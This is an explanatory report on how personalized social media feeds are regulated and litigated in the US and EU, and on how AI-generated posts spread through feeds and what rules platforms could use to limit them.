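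California currently restricts personalized feeds only when a platform knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms must also follow the attorney general's rules for assessing age. Even when parents consent to a personalized feed, it is limited to one hour a day by default, which they can change.

Both laws let individual parents decide. If most consent, a teenager whose parents refuse may miss the videos their peers are discussing. That would be a milder version of the trap US college students described with TikTok.

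### The free-speech dispute

The platforms argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers how they rank posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated Facebook's and YouTube's content-moderation choices as protected editorial decisions. It did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, first asked the courts to block SB 976 as a whole. In September 2025, the appeals court left most of the law in place in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson (2025). The judges held that a court would have to examine each company's feed, because some feeds express a platform's own message while others mostly reflect what users seem to want. They blocked a provision that let parents hide like counts. Davila had already blocked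 California's default limits on night-time notifications, which resemble those New York is about to enforce.

Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately and described how their feeds work. On 5 August 2026, Davila used those descriptions to rule against them. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected* (2026), he found that removing posts that break the platform's rules from the candidate pool is expressive, because people wrote those rules and they reflect moral judgments, but that scoring the remaining posts by the predicted chance of a like or comment is not.

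Each company said its ranking conveyed the message, in effect, that users would find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the ranking "is merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies' staff had chosen engagement as the goal, but he did not think choosing a goal expressed a message.

Some feeds do not simply reflect users' preferences. Facebook's 2018 point system favoured comments over likes, and X's ranking has favoured posts that matched users' own values less well. But a feed that departs from users' preferences doesn't necessarily express a message. To use this departure in its defence, a company might have to argue that it meant to promote particular ideas, which would be awkward if it presents its feed as a service to each user's tastes.

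Other critics focus on the rights of teenagers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that SB 976 stops young people from using tools that help them find other people's speech (Mackey, 2026, *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). Clay Calvert, a legal scholar writing for the Washington think tank AEI, similarly argues that the law makes it harder for minors to receive that speech efficiently. He also thinks Davila read *Moody* too narrowly.

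Davila answers that the law removes nothing from the platforms, since minors can still search for anything. This is a good answer for teenagers who know what to look for, but a weaker one for those who don't yet know that a support group or an unusual hobby exists, because a search box can't suggest it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supported California in court, answers the companies' claim better than the teenagers'. It says in an August 2026 statement that showing people whatever keeps them on a service is not expressive, unlike removing hate speech, and quotes the "mirror" passage in support (EPIC, 2026).

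The ruling is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further evidence could change the outcome. Later in August he refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal because he found they had not shown irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the appeal court that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

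In November 2026, NetChoice asked a federal judge to block New York's rules on feeds and overnight alerts, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). The state says the rules give parents a say in whether platforms may use these features for their children. NetChoice has also sued over a separate New York law on warning labels (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*).

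American courts are also hearing claims that platforms' designs have caused harm. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, does not protect Meta from the state's claims about its design. These cases concern other design features as well as ranking, so they won't settle whether a feed of followed accounts is safer.

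### The Dutch ruling on a user's choice of feed

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over users' right to an unprofiled feed. Facebook and Instagram made that feed hard to find and returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to preserve it, or pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

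The court ruled in a fast-track case a few weeks before a Dutch general election, and it gave weight to people's freedom to choose how they receive information. Meta said it would appeal and argued that EU regulators, not national courts, should handle such disputes.

This ruling needs less evidence of harm than the American laws do, because it protects a choice that users have already made. Its effect depends on how many people make that choice, and most participants in the 2023 experiment on X had kept the default feed.

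### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from their recommender systems (Article 34), and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks (Article 35). The Commission can therefore object to a personalized feed even when a platform offers an alternative.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. It argues that a constant supply of new videos puts people on "autopilot" and can lead to compulsive behaviour (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also faults TikTok for disregarding signs such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. Both habits were more common among the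 more addicted users in the donated TikTok histories, so they are sensible signs to watch.

The Commission also found TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommender, and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta, and separate ones about the safety of minors' TikTok accounts.

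The findings of 6 November 2026 concern the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. A single "what I eat in a day" video may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row are not. Unlike the rabbit hole that researchers looked for on YouTube, this one doesn't require the videos to become more extreme.

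The Commission says TikTok's safeguards fail because "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos, is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while. Bot tests by Kaplan and colleagues partly support the claim about the button, since rejected topics sometimes returned once an account watched them again. Commission officials analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but they are keeping their methods secret to stop platforms from gaming the tests, so outside researchers can't repeat them.

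Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's own risk assessment acknowledges the danger of repeated exposure but gives one rating to a whole category of "online engagement risks". TikTok lowers that rating from medium-high to medium after counting its safeguards, partly by citing how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Those figures don't measure dispersion, which applies to videos that don't break the rules.

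The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as watch time. The feed would still be interest-based. Re-sorting Twitter posts this way made feeds calmer but more one-sided. That is weak evidence about how the change would affect sad or body-image videos. Unhappy users may also ask for sad videos, so the change won't always stop TikTok from recommending them.

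TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. In September the Commission had proposed a KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

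### Evidence on minors

California's legislature cited findings that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one social media platform and that more than a third say they use social media constantly. It also cited the US Surgeon General's concerns about sleep, depression and self-harm. These findings concern social media as a whole and don't compare one kind of feed with another.

Most of the experiments that compare feeds used adult participants. Problematic use fell among EU TikTok users without personalization, which supports the American laws if teenagers react the same way. However, those users got a generic feed rather than posts from accounts they followed. Facebook's chronological feed reduced time on the app but showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

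A feed of followed accounts would keep out much of the harmful material that YouTube Shorts showed to test accounts set up as 13-year-olds. It would also show teenagers more posts from schoolmates, which would encourage the kind of comparison that probably made early Facebook harmful.

New users may benefit more than the experiments on adults suggest. A 13-year-old who opens a first account in New York after January 2027 will have to choose whom to follow largely without recommendations, unlike the adults in the X experiment.

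Because parents can turn the personalized feed back on, a mistaken default would harm families less than a ban would. Age checks still burden adults who must prove their age, and some parents will refuse to turn the feed on for reasons unrelated to their teenager's wellbeing.

TikTok may already have better evidence than any legislature has used. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal review showing that the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show whether the changes helped people in general, though not whether they would have helped Nasca.

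If the New York rules take effect, researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in states without such a law, as economists compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges that didn't have it yet. But the rules would change feeds and night-time notifications on the same day, so if teenagers slept better, researchers couldn't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

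## AI-generated posts in social feeds

Software can now generate posts, pictures and videos in any quantity at almost no cost. On a feed that recommends strangers' posts, people using that software can reach an audience without having followers, as spammers were doing on Facebook by 2023. A feed limited to friends or followed accounts would keep out many of these posts. It would still show AI-made material that people post to their own contacts, and posts from spammers who steal accounts that already have an audience.

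*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how viewers judge AI posts, distinguishes fully AI-generated content, where AI creates the whole image, video, text or audio, from partially AI-generated content, where AI alters existing material. A rule written for fully AI-generated content can also cover partially AI-generated content, such as a potter's photo with a background cleaned up by AI. Critics call low-quality AI-generated content "AI slop".

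### What cheap production changes

Low production costs can make it profitable to post videos in bulk even if almost none of them find an audience. Suppose a platform pays video makers 50 cents per thousand views, and one video in a thousand reaches a million people and earns $500, while the rest earn nothing. The average video then earns 50 cents. Someone who spends $20 worth of time on each video loses money, but someone whose software makes a video for 5 cents gains an average of 45 cents on each, and so has a reason to make 10,000 of them.

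The calculation works only if the platform shows every video to some strangers, as TikTok does when it tests new videos on a few hundred viewers. If a feed showed only followed accounts, the same 10,000 videos from an account with no followers would earn nothing.

A feed could also generate posts for each viewer. Engagement ranking can only choose among available posts, which limits how well a feed can hold someone's attention. A feed that made its own posts would never run out, unlike a feed of friends' posts. It could produce fifty versions of a video about restoring furniture, predict how long a particular viewer would watch each one, and show him the version with the longest predicted watch time. If part of the time people spend on personalized feeds is compulsive, such a feed could increase that part. On OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes, the best-known feeds of AI video, users chose what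 to make, according to the companies, so the feeds did not generate posts for each viewer.

### Facebook Pages that posted AI images

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median Page had 81,000 followers in April 2024. Log cabins and houses were the most common subject, appearing on 43 Pages, followed by children, wood carvings and Jesus.

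The Page owners seemed to want money or attention rather than political influence. Spam Pages posted striking images and put links in the first comment, often to websites full of ads. Scam Pages tried to sell nonexistent products or collect people's personal details. Together the images received hundreds of millions of views. One picture of a kitchen, from a Page that used to be about cooking, drew 40 million views and was among Facebook's ten most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

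DiResta and Goldstein suspect that recommendations helped AI images spread on Facebook. Posts from sources that users weren't connected to rose from 8% of views in the main feed in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, and to about 37% by the second quarter of 2026. After the researchers clicked on some AI images, their own feeds filled with more from Pages they didn't follow. Facebook had shown such images to two colleagues before they looked into the subject. These are anecdotes, and the researchers couldn't see how many of any post's views came from recommendations. Still, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that the software gathers some of the public content on Facebook and predicts what each user will engage with, so a Page can reach people who have never heard of it.

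Many of the Pages also had followers they hadn't earned. Fifty had changed their names, and the old name often referred to an unrelated subject. One called "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring rock band with about 9,400 followers. After the name changed at the end of December 2023, the Page gained roughly 300,000 followers within days, and its second post under the new name drew more than 32,000 likes. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the Page. Other Pages had belonged to a church, a windmill seller and a horse business.

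A feed of only friends' posts would have excluded all 125 Pages, since a Page can't be a friend. A feed of followed accounts would have blocked only the recommendations, so the rock band's original fans would still have seen AI-made pictures of scenery. The sample can't show how common theft was among AI Pages in general, because DiResta and Goldstein chose Pages that looked suspicious, partly by searching for repeated captions such as "Made it with my own hands". Meta told them it had acted against the inauthentic Pages and demoted the clickbait websites.

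### How much of the feed is AI-made

More recent measurements cover several platforms, but each counts something different.

| Measured by | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software | Social media posts its AI Vision tool scanned from mid-July 2026 | Over 18% overall, 42% on LinkedIn |
| Kapwing, which sells video-editing software | First 500 videos shown to a new TikTok account | 59% |
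| Kapwing | First 500 videos shown to a new YouTube Shorts account | 21% |
| Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization | Posts in Europe that it identified as misinformation | 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram |

The GPTZero figures come from Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, and cover 43 million posts. A detector's errors distort such a count. If it catches a share d of AI posts and wrongly flags a share e of human ones, the true share p follows from the flagged share f:

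p = (f − e) / (d − e)

With illustrative rates of d = 90% and e = 5%, a reading of 18% would mean that about 15% of posts were AI-made. The company also has a commercial interest in reporting a large number, and people who use its tool may not see typical feeds. Even so, LinkedIn is a network of professional contacts, so if the true share there is even half of the reported 42%, knowing an author is little protection against AI-written posts.

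The TikTok figure comes from a new account, when the feed has the least information about the user. People with a viewing history may see much less AI video, or more if they have watched it. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports the study, which also examined 10,742 videos in 20 popular categories and found that children's content was the worst affected, at 57%. According to Net Influencer, Kapwing counted videos with obvious AI visuals and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-made scripts and voices. Kapwing used one new account on each platform. It ran the YouTube test about six months before the TikTok test, so the gap between the platforms may partly reflect the spread of AI video in the meantime.

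Viewers subscribe to channels of AI-generated videos. RTTNews' *Study Finds Over 20% Of Videos Shown To New YouTube Users* reports that Kapwing examined 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels and found 278 that published only AI slop. These channels had a combined 221 million subscribers, an average of about 800,000 each, and an estimated $117 million a year in revenue. A YouTube feed limited to subscriptions would still show their videos to those subscribers.

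The figures from Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) are shares of misinformation, not of all posts, so they don't mean that a quarter of TikTok posts are AI-made or that AI posts are usually false. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that the AI-made misinformation in its sample had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok. These shares don't clearly count against interest-based feeds, because TikTok and YouTube, which have the highest shares, rely heavily on unconnected content, but so does Instagram, which has the lowest. Science Feedback attributes part of the difference to TikTok and YouTube carrying only video.

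### Belief and labels

Many people seem to take AI images for real ones. Facebook users congratulated a child shown with a painting in an AI-made picture. Posts captioned "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks" collected more than a million interactions between December 2023 and March 2024. Yet an image of Jesus as a crab, also presented as handmade, drew 209,000 reactions, and few of those people can have believed the caption. Some commenters warned others that the images were fake. Comments can't show what share of viewers was fooled, because most viewers write nothing and some admiring comments may have come from fake accounts.

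The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, found no AI labels on the Facebook images it sampled and no clear way for users to report an image as AI-made. Science Feedback described AI misinformation as still largely unlabelled in 2026. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people think about slop, reports that TikTok is expanding automatic labels and working with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file.

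Automatic labels repeat the detector's errors. At the same illustrative rates, if 153 of 1,000 posts were AI-made, the detector would correctly label about 138 and miss about 15. It would also label about 42 of the 847 human posts, so nearly a quarter of all labels would be wrong. DiResta and Goldstein warn that errors of both kinds could undo the benefit of labelling. They also want research on how labels change people's view of unlabelled posts, since viewers who get used to labels may trust the 15 missed AI posts more than before. A proper test would randomly assign people to feeds with and without labels, then ask them about both real and AI-made posts, because a label that made people distrust everything would look successful if tested only on AI posts.

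### Feeds made entirely of AI video

OpenAI and Meta both launched feeds of AI-made video in September 2025, with different stated rules. OpenAI presented its app, Sora, as a place for friends. Users could record their face and voice once and then let chosen people put them into videos, a feature called characters, or Cameo. The launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, said that the major platforms were moving away from the social graph and that Sora would by default favour people the user followed or interacted with. Meta put Vibes inside its Meta AI app and later tested a separate version in Brazil and Mexico.

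| | Sora | Vibes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference for people the user knows | Default feed "heavily biased towards people you follow or interact with" | None |
| Stated aim | Creation, not time spent in the feed | Creative inspiration and trying out Meta's tools |
| Personalization | Based on likes, follows, remixes, rough location and, unless turned off, ChatGPT history | Becomes "more personalized over time" |
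| Rules on using a person's likeness | Each person decides who may use theirs and can remove the videos | Each person chooses between nobody else, approved mutual followers, all mutual followers or everyone |

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) says that connected content would rank above unconnected content and that the app would remove low-quality posts made mainly as engagement bait. Parents could turn off personalization and control continuous scroll for their teenagers. Users could instruct the recommender in ordinary language, and OpenAI would ask them about their wellbeing from time to time.

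These rules made Sora a friend-based feed in which every post was AI-made, a combination that no earlier platform offered. But the document doesn't specify how strongly the feed favored connected content. The feed also considered signals such as views, likes, comments and the author's follower count, so a stranger's popular clip could still outrank a friend's if that preference was weak. The document describes intentions and has no figures on what users saw or how they felt.

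Outside accounts of Sora mainly cover its popularity and its problems. The app reached the top of Apple's download chart within 72 hours, with more than 164,000 downloads, according to *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026). Monthly downloads peaked at over three million in November 2025 and fell to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, which also reports that copyrighted material and deepfakes of well-known people circulated on the app. The fall in downloads is little evidence about the ranking, because downloads count new users, not how long existing ones stayed. The deepfakes show that a ranking that favored friends did not by itself keep out false videos of real people.

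In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to save staff time and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and the product ended on 26 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and had once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, links his TikTok use to Sora's closure, but the reason reported for the closure was computing cost. In October The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described a possible return as a professional tool rather than a social feed. OpenAI was negotiating to hand the technology to a startup that wants to sell it to film-makers, but the terms were unsettled, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*.

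Vibes outlasted Sora, and Meta's help pages still described the app in July 2026, including the likeness settings in the table (*How to create images and videos of yourself or others*). Meta cited strong early use when it began testing the separate version, which Social Media Today summed up as TikTok with every clip made by AI. Ella Dorn (2025) was more doubtful, asking in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether the short-video model can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. In Meta's announcement, *Introducing Vibes* (2025), friends appear only as people to send a finished video to. The announcement also invites users to cross-post to Facebook and Instagram Reels, so Vibes supplies AI video to ordinary feeds too.

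### Five rules for distributing AI posts

Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, notes that platforms encourage people to use AI tools while trying to limit the posts that result. The table compares five rules platforms could adopt. The evidence for each comes mostly from experiments on ordinary posts, so applying it to AI posts takes some guesswork.

| Rule | Harm it addresses | How spammers can evade it | Cost to honest creators who use AI |
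|---|---|---|---|
| Show only followed accounts | Slop and scams from strangers | Stolen or bought accounts, AI personas | Newcomers can't find an audience |
| Recommend strangers' posts up to a cap | Volume of slop, possibly compulsive use | More accounts, if the cap applies to each account | Fewer places, which popular posts will win |
| Limit how far a post can be reshared | False posts passed from person to person | Posting copies or variants as new | Work spreads less by word of mouth |
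| Label AI posts and let users filter them | Deception | Removing the record of origin | One label covers light editing and total invention |
| Rank by quality or provenance | False and low-quality posts | Imitating the signs of quality | Possible penalty for admitting AI use |

Limiting feeds to followed accounts would mainly make mass-produced posts less profitable, since a new account would earn nothing until people chose to follow it. The rule would work less well for adults with established accounts, because they would still see the accounts they already follow. On X, people who had followed new accounts they found in For You kept seeing them in Following, and YouTube viewers would keep the AI channels they have subscribed to. The rule would also make existing audiences more valuable, which would increase the reward for stealing a Page. An honest animator who uses AI and has 40 followers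 would lose the main way of being discovered.

Limiting the feed to friends would keep out posts from stolen Pages but encourage AI personas, fake people who befriend users. Parts of this method already exist. Researchers have documented fake profiles with AI-generated faces on Twitter and LinkedIn, and some of the scam accounts on Facebook talked to commenters who believed their posts, sometimes to get personal information. A language model could hold thousands of such conversations at once. Personas would reach people slowly, because each person has to accept a request. A hundred personas with 500 friends each would reach at most 50,000 people, fewer than the typical Page in the 2024 study had as followers. But those people would see the posts as coming from a friend, and might reshare them to friends who trust them. Platforms could give new accounts less reach until they had a history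 of ordinary contact, though that would also limit the reach of real newcomers.

A platform can cap the number of recommended posts each viewer sees or the reach of each account. Suppose a viewer sees 100 posts a day, 40 of them recommended, and half of the recommended ones are slop. If the platform allows only 10 recommended posts, the slop falls from 20 posts to 5, provided the mix stays the same. The mix may change, because the ten places go to the posts with the highest predicted engagement, and some slop is very engaging. A cap on each account's reach is much easier to evade. Six Facebook Pages in the 2024 study declared the same corporate owner, which would get six allowances under such a cap. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined 153 accounts on TikTok and Instagram that produce AI content at scale, which suggests that running many accounts is not difficult. Extra accounts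 don't defeat a viewer cap, because they compete for the same ten places. A viewer cap also leaves honest newcomers some chance of being seen.

Limits on reshare depth are better suited to long chains of reshares than to AI-generated spam. Ordinary Facebook users started most of the large chains of false posts in 2020, and removing reshares from feeds reduced how much people saw from untrustworthy sources but did not detectably change their beliefs. If every copy of a post leads to three more, there are 363 reshares after five steps, but only 12 if the platform stops the chain after two. A spammer could use AI tools to make 30 slightly different versions and start 30 chains, for 360 reshares in all. Matching software can catch exact copies, but varied ones are harder to detect. Depth limits would also do little about images that reach strangers through recommendations, as many of the AI images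 on Facebook appear to have done.

With labels and filters, viewers could keep the AI posts they like and drop the rest. Pinterest has added filters for AI images, but a filter can only remove what the platform recognizes, and a screenshot of an AI image is a new file without the original's record of its origin. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* points out that feeds also treat liking or sharing AI posts as a sign that users want more, which leaves the work of curation to users. In bot tests, TikTok's "Not Interested" button reduced unwanted topics, but Kaplan and colleagues caution that a measurable change may still fall short of what users expect from the button. Broad labels are a problem for creators, because a single label would put a corrected soundtrack in the same category as an invented disaster. More than a million YouTube channels used the platform's AI tools in December 2025,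 according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026).

Ranking by provenance, meaning a verified record of where a post came from, shares some of these problems. A record can show that a camera took a picture, but not that the caption is true. It would not have shown that the real photographs of ballot boxes shared on WhatsApp in Brazil as evidence of fraud were misleading. If a platform ranked AI posts lower, creators who admitted using AI would lose reach to those who hid it. People whose phones or editing programs don't attach records would also lose reach.

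Ranking by quality has better evidence behind it, and it can treat a good AI animation and a good hand-drawn one alike. Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election seem to have cut the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources. But those measures relied partly on knowing which sources had a poor record, and a spammer can abandon a bad account and start another. To counter this, the ranking would have to start new accounts low, which would hurt honest beginners, and spammers could still get around it by stealing a Page with a good reputation. Quality ranking also has to measure something other than popularity. Researchers have ranked posts by constructive traits such as compassion, but nobody has shown that the same classifiers would detect a pleasant, well-written post from a persona that exists to sell a fake product.

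A platform could also stop paying for AI slop. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* reports that creator payments help to fund it on TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and Science Feedback found that platforms were financially supporting accounts that repeatedly spread misleading posts. In the invented example, ending payments would turn a gain of 45 cents per video into a loss of 5 cents without changing anyone's feed. Ending payments would not have stopped the Facebook spammers of 2024, who earned their money from ads on their own websites, so platforms would also have to reduce the reach of posts that send people to such sites.
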